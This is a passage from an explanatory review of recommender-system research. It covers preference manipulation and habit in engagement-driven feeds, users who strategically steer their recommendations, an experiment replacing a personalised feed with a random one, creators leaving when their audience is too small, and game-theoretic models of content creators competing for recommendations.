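In practice, a platform would have to rely on the learned model of users for both training and evaluation. When the team did this, the ranking of the policies stayed the same. However, the model overestimated the combined score of the policy trained only on engagement, which most needed checking, at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. Its estimate for the policy with the safe scores was much closer, at 15.15 compared with a true score of 15.52.

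The table also shows why it is hard to choose which of a user's preferences should count. Judging a policy by users' later preferences rewards it whenever it gets them to like what it recommends, while judging it by their earlier ones penalises changes that come from education, discovery and growing up. Under the policy with the safe scores, the recommendations suited users' initial tastes better (6.21) than their tastes at the time (5.28), and a user could reasonably object to that. Carroll and colleagues call the initial preferences a "very crude" standard and say they don't want a system that actively keeps people the same.

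Random recommendations let people's preferences change, but they aren't neutral. A random list reflects what is in the catalogue, and in the simulation it also moved users' tastes, in the opposite direction from the trained policies. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to know how people's preferences would develop if they could see all the content and had full control over the process, but no data on such people exist. They hedge by combining the standards, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the weights still determine how much a person's past preferences can override their present ones.

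The simulation shows that the incentive can work as described in a setting built to contain it. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of this manipulation happens in practice.

### Habits

People can also use a platform more without liking it more. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, model habitual use as a game between a user and a recommender, each learning from its own rewards. The user values an action in two ways, by planning ahead and by habit, which repeats whatever has paid off before:

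Q = β Q(planning) + (1 − β) Q(habit)

Suppose opening the app has a value of 2 under planning and 8 under habit, while going for a walk has a value of 6 under planning and 4 under habit. If β, the weight on planning, is 0.8, the walk scores higher, at 5.6 to 3.2. Lowering β to 0.2 puts the app ahead, at 6.8 to 4.4, although these values are unchanged.

In the simulated environment, a short session has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, and long sessions can have unpleasant after-effects. Each type of user was simulated 200 times, for 100,000 steps each time. When the recommender only maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly settled into compulsive use. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left, and few users ended up between these two outcomes.

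Livella and colleagues then gave the recommender a second module that earns rewards when users stay away from content and loses them when sessions run long. This reduced compulsive use, but many users eventually quit altogether. Balanced use became more stable when the module promoting engagement learned more slowly, and more stable still when both modules learned from every interaction. These results come from synthetic users in an environment whose designers decided in advance what counts as harm. The study is useful because it shows that a rise in viewing can come from a habit that conflicts with the user's own plans, which someone looking only at clicks would mistake for enthusiasm.

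### Users who steer the recommender

Some users know that their clicks train the system and choose what to click with that in mind. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) distinguishes naive users, who do whatever is best for them at the moment, from strategic users, who consider how their behaviour will affect later recommendations.

Their main example involves horror films and comedies. Suppose a viewer likes eight of a platform's ten horror films and two of its ten comedies. The platform's model has only three types of user: those who click on horror, those who click on comedy and those who click on both. If the viewer clicks on everything they like, the platform assigns them to the last type and splits the feed evenly, so they enjoy half of what they see. If they ignore even the comedies they like, the feed becomes almost entirely horror and they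 enjoy about 80% of it. The platform also benefits because it gets more clicks.

The platform can make mistakes when it uses the same data to evaluate a change. Suppose it considers showing fewer violent films. In its data, a viewer never clicks on comedies, so it predicts that replacing horror with comedy will reduce clicks. But the viewer was avoiding comedies only because of the old policy, and may start clicking on them under the new one. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can predict its current results correctly and still expect a change to reduce clicks when it would increase them.

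Collecting more data under the old policy doesn't solve this, since the data are already accurate about how people behave under that policy. The prediction can fail badly even if the platform's model can represent almost any pattern of behaviour and the new policy differs only slightly from the old one, because a small change can make a different way of clicking worthwhile. A richer model of users can even reduce the platform's clicks. If it adds a user type that fits the horror fan's selective clicking more closely but gets a worse feed, the fan has to abandon a tactic that had benefited both the fan and the platform.

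Switching to signals that users don't know about, such as how long they linger on a post, helps only until they find out. Cen and colleagues recommend removing users' reasons to steer their recommendations, for example by offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. They assume in their proofs that users understand the policy perfectly. They expect imperfect understanding to make the problems worse but leave that case to later work.

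In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) used a laboratory experiment to test whether people steer their recommendations. They recruited 750 people to use a specially built music player and analysed the behaviour of 657. Everyone heard randomly selected songs, so the recommendations could not explain differences between groups. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others were told only that the study concerned the general population's taste in music. After a five-minute warm-up, some participants were told that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some that it would give more weight to listening time, and some were told nothing new.

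In the next five minutes, people who had heard about likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. Expecting personal recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes and 3.0 quick skips, and reduced the time people spent on each song. They seemed to be giving up some immediate enjoyment to provide more feedback.

Participants may have been trying to do what the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue against this, pointing out that people told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than those told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention the buttons. People who expected recommendations also paused and rewound more, which the instructions didn't mention either. But if people respond to information about the algorithm to improve their own recommendations, those expecting recommendations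 should respond more strongly. The experiment found no clear sign of this, so some participants may simply have wanted to be helpful.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of respondents described steering recommendations on the platforms they normally use. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied widely across ten attempts. Some people browse privately, keep separate accounts, or ignore songs they like so they won't get too many similar ones. One participant hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. A recommender that takes this click at face value would wrongly infer that the participant liked the song, even if it correctly inferred an interest in punk.

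### Replacing a personal feed with a random one

The largest experiment on these questions took place on an Indian video and image platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, calls it TipTop to protect its identity. From February to the end of 2023, the platform switched off personalisation for 2 million randomly chosen users and kept 6 million others as a control group.

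TipTop ranks posts using embeddings. For treated users, it replaced the embedding learned from their behaviour with one drawn at random from a region around the control group's average. Their feeds resembled those of random, fairly typical users rather than an even sample of all posts. Kalra analysed the first month for 231,814 active users who had chosen Hindi. He counted a post as toxic if its text scored above 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale of Perspective, a Google tool for detecting abusive language.

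Treated users saw 27% fewer toxic posts, about 14 in the month instead of 19. They also spent 35% less time on the platform and viewed 14% fewer posts of any kind, so the new mix of posts accounts for only part of the drop in exposure. In a February 2026 talk, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, Kalra (2026) attributed the drop mainly to people with a greater interest in toxic content using the platform less.

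Users shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than in the number they saw. Kalra reports that the rate of sharing per toxic post viewed rose by 18%. The average drops in posts shared and posts seen imply a rise of only about 10%, so the 18% figure is presumably an average of each user's own rate.

The effects depended on what people had seen before. Among the fifth of users with the most toxic feeds, views of toxic posts fell by 49%, shares of toxic posts by 34% and total views by 23%. These users also reported spending more time on other platforms, where they may have found similar posts. The fifth with the least toxic feeds saw about 13 toxic posts instead of ten, but did not share more toxic posts. A survey of over 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the treated and control groups, with estimates precise enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points.

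Kalra concludes that tastes largely determine behaviour and that users are hard to change. The paper's statistical model supports this with an elasticity of 0.16, meaning that a 1% fall in the proportion of toxic content in what people see reduces the proportion in what they share by 0.16%. But this estimate assumes that each person's underlying preferences are fixed, so the model can't be used to test whether exposure changes them.

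The higher rate of sharing has other possible explanations. Many people use TipTop to find posts to forward on WhatsApp, and someone who wants to send a certain number of political posts will share a larger fraction when fewer appear. Users who noticed that their feed had changed may also have shared more of their favourite kind of post to get the old feed back. This would not have worked with random embeddings, but the users had no way of knowing that.

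The experiment is strong evidence that removing a personalised feed does not quickly change the tastes that go with it, but much weaker evidence on whether personalisation helped to create those tastes. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, people who become less impressionable over time would barely react to a new feed, even if the old one had formed their preferences. The model also predicts that people who dislike toxic posts will not come to like them after seeing more. This matches the behaviour of the group with the least toxic feeds, although three extra posts in a month is a weak test. To find out how far personalisation forms tastes, a platform would have to vary the feeds of people who have just joined, whereas Kalra's sample includes only people who had already viewed at least 200 posts in the baseline month.

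## Providers who leave when their audience is too small

Recommendations also affect which providers stay on a platform. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, model how providers leave when their audience is too small. Time runs in epochs of equal length, for example months. During an epoch, users send queries and the platform answers each one with a provider, which gives the user a reward equal to the match score. At the end of the epoch, each provider compares the audience they received with their viability threshold, the least audience they need in order to stay on the platform. Those who fall short leave for good. If E_k(c) is provider c's audience in epoch k and ν_c is the threshold, the set of active providers after epoch k is

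V_k = { c in V_{k−1} : E_k(c) ≥ ν_c }

No providers join or return in this model, so the set of providers can only shrink and must eventually stop changing. The providers who remain form the equilibrium. Different policies lead to different equilibria, so a platform's choice of policy also determines which providers stay.

### Who pays to keep a provider

The paper's first example has three providers, here called A, B and C, at positions 0, 2 and 4 on a line. A user's reward is 2 minus the distance to the recommended provider, with a minimum of zero. Six users send one query each per period, and each provider needs two users per period to stay. The table gives each user's reward, with the recommended provider in brackets.

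| User | Position | Myopic policy, first period | Myopic policy, later periods | Policy with subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 (A) | 2 (A) | 2 (A) |
| 2 | 0 | 2 (A) | 2 (A) | 2 (A) |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.1 (A) | 1.1 (A) | 0.9 (B) |
| 4 | 2 | 2 (B) | 2 (B) | 2 (B) |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.1 (B) | 1.1 (B) | 0.9 (C) |
| 6 | 4 | 2 (C) | 0 (B) | 2 (C) |
| Total | | 10.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |

The myopic policy sends each user to the nearest provider. Provider C gets only one user and leaves after the first period. User 6 then gets B's content, which is worth nothing to them.

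To keep C, the platform can send user 5 there. That would leave B one user short, so it also moves user 3 from A to B. All three providers now have two users, and welfare is 9.8 in every period. This is 0.4 less than the myopic policy yields in the first period, but the total after two periods is 19.6, compared with 18.4 under the myopic policy.

Users 3 and 5 each lose 0.2 per period for as long as the policy runs and get nothing in return, while user 6 gains 2 per period from the second period on. Mladenov and colleagues describe the redirected users as a subsidy to the provider, although no money changes hands. The total depends on which users the platform redirects. Sending user 3 straight to C would also keep all three providers, but user 3 would then get nothing and the total would be 9.1.

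The trade-off is much less attractive in the paper's second example, where one provider needs ten users and has nine, each of whom gets a reward of 0.1. The platform can keep this provider by redirecting a tenth user, who loses 0.8 per period. Total welfare rises from 5.4 to 5.5, so a platform that maximises the total would redirect this user, even though they lose eight times as much as each of the nine others gains.

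### Choosing which providers to keep

With more than a handful of providers, the platform needs a systematic way to find the best subsidies. Let Q_q be the expected number of queries of type q in an epoch, π_{q,c} the share of them that the platform sends to provider c, and r(q,c) the reward. The variable y_c is 1 if the platform keeps provider c and 0 if it does not. The problem is then to maximise

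Σ_q Σ_c Q_q π_{q,c} r(q,c)

subject to three conditions:

- Σ_c π_{q,c} = 1, so every query gets an answer.
- π_{q,c} ≤ y_c, so only providers the platform keeps receive any queries.
- Σ_q Q_q π_{q,c} ≥ ν_c y_c, so every provider it keeps reaches their threshold.

The platform can use the solution in every epoch, sending users only to providers who will reach their thresholds. The other providers leave after the first epoch, and nothing changes afterward. Another policy may do better for a while, as the myopic one did in the first period of the example, but no policy achieves higher average welfare in the long run.

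Only users' rewards appear in the objective, so the platform supports a provider when that benefits users as a whole and lets the others leave. A simpler rule would guarantee every provider a minimum audience, but De Pasquale and colleagues give an example that shows its drawback. One creator with broad appeal receives about 95% of all exposure, a niche creator receives 5%, and a third, whose content no group of users prefers, receives none. The guarantee keeps the niche creator on the platform, but it also forces the platform to recommend the third.

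The hard part is choosing the values of y. Once the platform has decided which providers to keep, finding the best way to distribute the queries is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But with 50 providers, there are more than a million billion possible sets of providers to keep. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case exactly in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

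Mladenov and colleagues offer two ways around this. One is to add providers one at a time, always choosing the one that raises welfare most. An extra provider adds less when users already have others to choose from, which lets them prove that a fast algorithm can guarantee at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best possible welfare. The other is to let y take any value between 0 and 1, solve the resulting linear program, and round the answers. Before rounding, the solution may set y to 0.5 for a provider who needs 80 users and send only 40, too few for a real provider to stay. The rounding method does not have the same guarantee, but it was faster and did at least as well in preliminary tests, so the team used it in the main experiments.

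### Simulations of the matching policy

The main comparison had 50 providers and about 4,500 users. Each user received one recommendation per epoch for ten epochs, and each provider needed 80 users to stay. Keeping all 50 providers would therefore have taken 4,000 of the roughly 4,500 recommendations in each epoch.

In a skewed version of the data, some topics were popular, while others had small but loyal audiences. Welfare was the negative of the distance between users and providers, so its maximum was zero. Average welfare was −5.68 with 34.4 surviving providers under the myopic policy, and −3.40 with 42.0 under the rounded linear program. When topics were about equally popular, welfare was −2.41 with 43.8 survivors under the myopic policy, and −1.23 with 48.0 under the linear program. So the myopic policy can drive providers away even without a sharp divide between mainstream and niche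 topics, though the losses were larger with one.

The team also calculated each user's regret, which is how much less they get than they would under a policy designed for them alone. Such a policy keeps the user's favourite providers active, however this affects everyone else. In this simulation, about 900 users received four recommendations per epoch and each provider needed nine users. A factor γ set how quickly further recommendations lost value. The second was worth γ times as much as an equally good first one, the third γ² times, and so on.

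| γ | Policy | Average welfare | Highest regret of any user | Surviving providers (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Myopic | 13.49 | 10.17 | 11.8 |
| 0.1 | Linear program | 18.02 | 7.24 | 47.2 |
| 1 | Myopic | 48.59 | 36.62 | 11.8 |
| 1 | Linear program | 63.62 | 37.89 | 34.2 |

With γ at 0.1, users care little about recommendations after the first, so the platform can use the other three to support providers with little harm to users. Even the user with the highest regret does better than under the myopic policy. With γ at 1, users lose the full value of every recommendation the platform redirects. The platform then keeps fewer providers, and the highest regret is slightly higher than under the myopic policy, although the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. A platform that wants to protect the worst-off user can subtract the highest regret, multiplied by a weight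 of its choice, from the welfare it maximises.

The myopic policy lost three-quarters of the 50 providers here because it concentrated recommendations on a few of them, not because there were too few users overall. If every place in a user's list counts towards the threshold, about an eighth of the recommendations would have been enough to keep all 50.

Mladenov and colleagues also ran simulations using embeddings learned from real data, with MovieLens films and Twitter accounts from 2010 as the providers. These markets were far more crowded. With a threshold of ten, 1,000 users could sustain at most 100 of the 250 films, and 566 users could sustain at most 56 of the 300 Twitter accounts. In both cases, the linear program kept more providers than the myopic policy and gave users higher average utility. However, only the tastes came from real data. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves,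 and films do not leave when too few people watch them. The simulations therefore show that realistic tastes can produce harmful departures if such thresholds exist, but not how often this happens.

### When users leave too

In the six-user example, user 6 stayed even when the platform had nothing worthwhile to offer. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) models users who can leave as well. The platform matches each user with K creators per period, and a user leaves if any of them is too poor a match or if fewer than K creators remain. Creators leave if too few users see their content. Both kinds of departure are permanent.

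One of their examples shows how a small shortfall can spread. They place users and creators along an arc, but a straight line produces the same chain. Suppose six creators stand at 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and six users at 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 14. Each user receives two creators and tolerates a distance of at most 4, and each creator needs two users. The user-centric policy, which is myopic, gives everyone the two nearest creators. The following then happens:

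1. The creator at 0 reaches only the user at 1, and leaves.
2. The user at 1 now receives the creators at 3 and 6. The second is 5 away, so the user leaves.
3. The creator at 3 has lost a user and reaches only the one at 4, so this creator leaves too.
4. The user at 4 now receives the creators at 6 and 9. The second is again 5 away, and the user leaves.

The same steps repeat along the line until only the creators at 12 and 15 and the users at 13 and 14 remain. These two users are close to both creators, so each creator has the required audience of two and the departures stop. A longer line would also end with two users and two creators, so a platform that started with a thousand of each would lose 99.8% of both.

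Huttenlocher and colleagues compare this with a forward-looking algorithm, which maximises users' total long-run engagement and accounts for both kinds of departure. In the example, it gives the creators at 0 and 3 to the users at 1 and 4, those at 6 and 9 to the users at 7 and 10, and the last two to the users at 13 and 14. Everybody stays, and the only drawback is that the users at 4 and 10 each receive a creator 4 away instead of one 2 away.

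New users can break the chain only if the platform grows fast enough or the newcomers have the right tastes. If each user in the example stands for a group of identical people, and the platform gains one more group's worth of users spread at random, the creators at the failing end will usually still have too few users.

These examples use carefully chosen positions for users and creators, so Huttenlocher and colleagues also studied random ones. One theorem covers the case where the creators' total demand for users exactly equals the number of recommendations available and each user must receive more than half of all creators. As the number of users grows, the user-centric policy's expected engagement falls to a tiny fraction of the forward-looking algorithm's. With ten creators, that fraction is at most about 3% for six recommendations per user and at most about 0.15% for seven. These bounds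 assume that the forward-looking algorithm can almost always keep some users and creators.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. When demand equals supply, if one creator has more than the required audience, another must have less. If each user needs seven of ten creators, the departure of four is enough to make every user leave. Real users see a tiny fraction of a platform's creators and would hardly notice if four left. In simulations with six creators, the user-centric policy performed nearly as well as the forward-looking one when each user received one or two recommendations, and did very badly only when users were recommended most of the creators.

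Another of their results is closer to the situation of a large platform. If the number of creators grows while the number of users stays the same, the user-centric policy's relative performance falls towards zero, because it divides the audience among so many creators that hardly any of them has enough users to stay. The forward-looking algorithm cannot keep most of these creators either, since there are not enough recommendations to go round, but it does better by concentrating users on fewer creators. Avoiding a collapse in a crowded market therefore means letting most creators leave rather than spreading exposure evenly.

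Allowing users to leave also makes the best policy much harder to find. Suppose each user likes only two creators, and each creator needs all the users who like them. Then two creators who share a fan cannot both survive. Finding the largest set of survivors is like finding the largest group of guests at a party in which no two know each other. That problem is hard even to approximate. Huttenlocher and colleagues use this connection to prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result in every case, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

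Simple rules can still work well in ordinary cases. One such rule starts with the creator who has the fewest potential users and assigns that creator as many users as possible, taking some from creators who have more than they need. In tests with six creators and a growing number of users, the better version of this rule achieved at least 80% of the forward-looking algorithm's average engagement.

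### Known thresholds, fixed content and permanent exit

Both models assume that the platform knows exactly how large an audience each provider needs. In the six-user example, if C actually needed only one user, the myopic policy would keep every provider and yield 10.2 per period, and the subsidies would waste 0.4 each time. If C needed three, the platform would redirect users 3 and 5 and still lose C. Mladenov and colleagues suggest sending providers somewhat more users than the estimated threshold. This guards against underestimating what a provider needs but wastes more when the platform overestimates it.

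*Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems* (Ben-Porat and Torkan, 2023) drops the assumption that the platform already knows what each provider is worth to users. In its model, providers leave if they receive too few recommendations in a period such as a month, while the platform is still learning which of them its users need. The platform may have to subsidise a provider before it knows whether the subsidy is worthwhile, because it can learn nothing more about a provider who has left. With the paper's algorithms, the average loss per recommendation from learning shrinks towards zero over time. The recommendations that test a provider also help keep that provider on the platform.

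*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) analyses a case in which only the creators know how able they are. The least able creators are inactive even under the arrangement that is best for viewers, so a departure does not by itself show that the policy has failed. The need to make money can exclude more creators, and survival is especially hard in categories with small audiences.

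Assuming that content stays fixed is less realistic, since providers may change topic or post less instead of leaving. Either response changes the value of a subsidy. For instance, if B in the six-user example were willing to move its content towards user 6, losing C would do less harm.

Assuming that exit is permanent may overstate the harm from departures. On X, where volunteers write Community Notes that add context to posts, many authors stop after their first note. Yet *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the programme has attracted new authors faster than it has lost existing ones. If newcomers make similar content, users lose little when one provider leaves.

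Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, replace the sharp threshold with gradual growth and decline. They divide providers into groups, and each group moves part of the way towards the size that its current exposure can support:

new size = (1 − η) × old size + η × supported size

If a group has 100 providers, its exposure supports 60, and η is 0.5, the group shrinks to 80, then 70, then 65. If the platform later restores the exposure, the group grows again. Viewer numbers follow a similar rule, based on satisfaction instead of exposure. A larger group of providers offers better content.

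The myopic policy can do badly even without permanent exit. In one simulation by Kiyohara and colleagues, it led to lower long-run welfare than choosing providers at random, because it concentrated exposure on some groups and the others shrank. But they also prove that the myopic policy is optimal if all the relationships are linear and growth improves content equally in every group, because no group then has special potential for growth that would be lost by neglecting it.

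In simulations by Mladenov and colleagues, by contrast, a policy that picked providers at random, with better matches more likely, did worse than the myopic one. The difference may come from how providers respond to exposure. When growth is gradual, a few extra viewers help any group a little. With a sharp threshold, extra viewers help only if they bring a provider up to the required number, so spreading them thinly can worsen users' matches without keeping any provider from leaving.

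### Evidence from real platforms

The models assume that a small audience makes providers leave. Providers with small audiences may well leave more often, but that alone does not establish the cause, because someone who is losing interest may post less or let a profile go out of date, and get less attention as a result. Testing the assumption requires an experiment that changes how much attention providers get and tracks who stays.

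LinkedIn, the professional network, ran such an experiment before 2020. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, describe how it added a term for creators to the formula that ranks posts in the feed:

score = α × value to the reader + (1 − α) × chance of a reaction × value of that reaction to the creator

In the first version, the last factor was e^(−a), where a is the number of reactions the creator could expect. This factor is 1 for a creator who expects no reactions and about 0.05 for one who expects three, so the formula favoured posts by people who would otherwise get little response. LinkedIn set α so that readers' activity stayed about the same. It then changed the feeds of some creators' contacts and measured the creators' own activity. The number who kept creating content from one week to the next was 5.26% higher than without the new term (p = 0.02). A refined version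 that estimated how strongly each person responds to feedback added another 3.5%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.19).

This is fairly good evidence that attention keeps people posting, but weaker evidence for the models of departure, because someone who skips a week has not necessarily left. LinkedIn also increased reactions, which may matter more to creators than how many people see a post. In LinkedIn's other data, the chance of posting again rose with feedback, quickly at first and then more slowly. The viability threshold is therefore best understood as a simplification of this curve, at least for people who do not post for a living.

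A more recent experiment measured departures directly on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job-matching service that recommends candidates to recruiters, so the candidates are the providers here. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) report that candidates with few recent matches were much more likely to stop using the service, while further matches made little difference to those who already had several. For four weeks in November and December 2025, the service raised the ranking of candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages from recruiters, as long as they were a reasonable match for the job. About 3,000 recruiters saw the new ranking and about 3,000 saw the old one.

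The odds that a candidate would stop logging in were 4.3% lower in the treatment group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.128). The estimates were more favourable for candidates who had received little exposure before the test, but none was statistically significant either. Ute and colleagues found no sign that companies became more likely to leave.

The design made an effect hard to detect. Ute and colleagues assigned recruiters at random but measured what happened to candidates, and recruiters from both groups had seen about 70% of the candidates in each group. The analysis included only candidates whom at least one recruiter saw during the test. The new ranking could change which candidates were seen, so the two groups may have differed for reasons other than the treatment. Four weeks may also be too short for a few extra messages to affect someone's decision to stay.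 The result doesn't confirm that low exposure drives candidates away, but it gives little reason to doubt it.

The closest evidence for chains of departures comes from the streaming platform Twitch. A 2022 study by Qian and Xie, cited by Huttenlocher and colleagues, found that when a star left, people watched less in the star's categories, and smaller creators of similar content put in less effort. If viewers always stayed, as Mladenov and colleagues assume, the star's audience would have moved to these smaller creators and helped them survive. The fall in viewing fits the model in which users leave too, but the smaller creators cut back without necessarily quitting, and a star is very unlikely to leave because of too small an audience.

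## Providers who choose what to make: competition for recommendations

A creator with too small an audience can change topic instead of leaving. The best topic depends on what other creators are making, so researchers model the choice of content as a game.

Suppose a platform has 90 sports fans and 10 travel fans. Each creator covers one topic, and creators who cover the same topic share its fans equally. If n creators all make sports content, each has an audience of 90/n, while one who switched to travel would have an audience of 10. With up to nine creators, 90/n is at least 10, so nobody gains by switching and this is an equilibrium. The travel fans get nothing, although one creator could serve them all without any loss to the sports fans. If a tenth creator joins, each audience falls to 9 and one creator moves to travel. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) use a similar market in *How Bad is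 Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* to show how competition can leave a minority unserved.

If each served fan gets a benefit of 1, welfare is 90 at this equilibrium and could be 100, so the price of anarchy is 1.11. The price of anarchy is higher when there are more small groups. With nine creators and eight groups of 10 like the travel fans, everyone making sports content is still an equilibrium, but welfare is 90 out of a possible 170, so the price of anarchy is 1.89. The worst case for n creators in a game like this is 2 − 1/n, so competition can reduce users' welfare to just over half of what is possible.

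More elaborate models differ in what creators can make and in what earns them a reward. The reward rule largely determines how much users can lose.

### A policy that sometimes shows nothing

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, the 2018 paper by Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, assumes that creators earn the same amount each time the platform shows their item, however much the user likes it. In one example, the first creator can make item X or item Y, and the second can make only item Z. The table shows how well each item matches each of three users.

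| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (first creator) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Y (first creator) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Z (second creator) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the platform shows everyone the best match, the first creator wins users 2 and 3 by making X, but only user 3 by making Y. The creator therefore makes X, and the users' total benefit is 2.0 instead of 2.6. User 3 loses the most, getting an item worth 0.2 when the same creator could have made one worth 0.9.

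Competition may also never settle. Suppose two creators each choose one of three items to make for three users. Two users prefer the second item to the first, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the first to the third. As in rock-paper-scissors, whatever the creators are making, at least one of them can win two users by switching. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz use a game of this kind to prove that the problem isn't limited to the best-match policy. They require a policy to treat equally good matches equally, favour the best match, never show a worthless item, and choose what to show each user without regard to the others. No policy that meets these conditions and always shows something can guarantee an equilibrium in which each creator settles on one item.

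They therefore let the platform sometimes show nothing. Their policy uses the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a joint gain according to what each participant adds. For each user, the platform draws a random number between 0 and 1. It then picks at random among the items whose match with the user is at least that high, or shows nothing if there are none. If the first creator makes Y, for example, user 3 sees Y whenever the number falls between 0.1 and 0.9, and half the time when it is below 0.1, for a total chance of 0.85.

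A weak match now brings fewer expected displays, even when it is the best one available. The first creator can expect 1.6 displays with Y and 0.7 with X, so makes Y. The users' total benefit is 2.145, which is better than 2.0 but below 2.6 because the platform sometimes shows the worse item or nothing. Under this policy, creators who keep switching to whatever gets them more expected displays always reach an equilibrium.

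At that equilibrium, creators together get at least about half the maximum number of displays. Users have no such guarantee if seeing nothing is worth nothing to them, because their price of anarchy then has no upper limit under either the Shapley policy or the best-match policy. The Shapley policy suits advertising in apps better, because a user who sees no advertisement loses nothing. If seeing none is as good as seeing a perfect match, the users' price of anarchy is at most 4, or at most 1.76 according to numerical calculations.

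### Why exploration can discourage niche content

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, let creators place their content anywhere in the embedding space, as long as every item's vector has length 1. Creators again want exposure, here the share of users' attention that they capture. If mᵢ is the match between a user and item i, the chance that the user sees this item is

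exp(mᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ/τ)

When τ is close to zero, the best match gets almost all the attention. A higher τ spreads attention more evenly, which can represent the platform exploring, users looking at items lower in a list, or users behaving unpredictably.

In an invented example, half the users are sports fans at (1, 0) and half are travel fans at (0, 1). Three creators make mixed content at (0.71, 0.71), and a fourth is deciding what to make. Another mixed item would get 25% of all attention. With τ at 0.1, a pure sports item would get 86% of the sports fans' attention and almost none of the travel fans', or 43% overall, so the fourth creator would get more attention by specialising. With τ at 1, the sports item would get only 31% of the sports fans' attention and 14% of the travel fans', or 22.5% overall, so the creator would do better with mixed content.

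Exploration brings the specialist some attention from outside the niche, but it reduces the specialist's advantage within the niche by more. As τ grows, a better match with any user brings roughly the same small gain in exposure, so creators do best by raising their average match. Hron and colleagues prove that, for a high enough τ, having every creator aim at the average user is almost an equilibrium, meaning that no creator can gain more than a negligible amount by aiming elsewhere.

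This goes against the common expectation that exploration makes content more diverse, but it applies only to the kind of exploration in the model, where the platform permanently spreads attention across all items. Pinterest's effort to give fresh content a chance was narrower. A platform that uses such a trial to find a new item's best audience may make niche content more attractive to produce. A low τ also has a drawback, because there may be no equilibrium in which each creator settles on one item.

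Hron and colleagues propose using such models to audit a recommender before launch. They trained recommenders on film ratings from MovieLens and listening data from Last.fm, then had 10 or 100 simulated creators adjust their content in small steps to gain exposure. With τ at 1, all the creators ended up at the same point, whether the embeddings had 3 entries or 50, but with lower values of τ they formed separate clusters. The number of entries also affected whom the simulated creators made content for. Men made up 71% of the MovieLens users, and the creators' content favoured men's predicted tastes more strongly with 50 entries than with 3.

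### When creators specialise, and why it can be profitable

In exposure games, every kind of content costs the same to make. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) drops this assumption. In its model, the platform shows each user the item that matches them best, and a creator's reward is the number of users their item wins minus the cost of making it. The direction of an item's vector represents its genre, and the length represents its quality. An item of quality q costs q^β, where β is at least 1, and a higher β makes top quality disproportionately expensive.

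No creator can settle on a single item in this model. If two creators tie for a user, either can win that user by raising quality very slightly. If there are no ties, a creator who has users can lower quality very slightly, keep them all and save money. At equilibrium, creators therefore choose at random from a range of items, with fixed probabilities. Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret this randomness as differences between creators. They count creators as specialising when the range includes more than one genre.

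Whether this happens depends on how much it costs to please different users with one item. Take sports fans at (1, 0) and travel fans at (0, 1) again. An item worth 1 to both groups has the vector (1, 1), a quality of √2 and a cost of 2^(β/2). Two separate items, each worth 1 to one group, cost 2 in total. The combined item costs 1.41 if β is 1, and 4 if β is 4. The costs are equal when β is 2, and creators specialise above that value. For two groups of equal size whose tastes lie at an angle θ, the threshold is

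β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

This gives a threshold of 2 for an angle of 90 degrees, 4 for 60 degrees and about 15 for 30 degrees. It is easier to serve both groups with one item when their tastes are closer. The threshold does not depend on the number of creators.

For any set of users, each possible item of quality 1 can be described by a list of its values to the users, each raised to the power β. An equilibrium with one genre exists exactly when no weighted average of these lists has a higher product across users than the best single item's list. In the example, the item midway between the groups has a product of 2^(−β), and an even mix of the two specialised items has a product of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The single item is at least as good only if β is 2 or less, which agrees with the formula. When all creators do stay in one genre, it is the one that maximises the product of the users' match scores,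 a compromise between a high total and an equal distribution.

Specialisation also affects profits. In a single genre, creators can compete only on quality, and they raise it until the expected cost equals the expected reward, leaving no profit. With two creators, one user at each of the two positions, and β above 2, each creator wins one user on average and spends 2/β, for a profit of 1 − 2/β, or 0.5 if β is 4. They make this profit because they often choose different genres, so each can win a user without producing the highest quality.

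Users may not share in this gain. They get content closer to their tastes, but creators face less pressure to raise quality, and Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open which effect matters more. Creators' profits still shrink towards zero as more of them join, because they compete for the same number of users.

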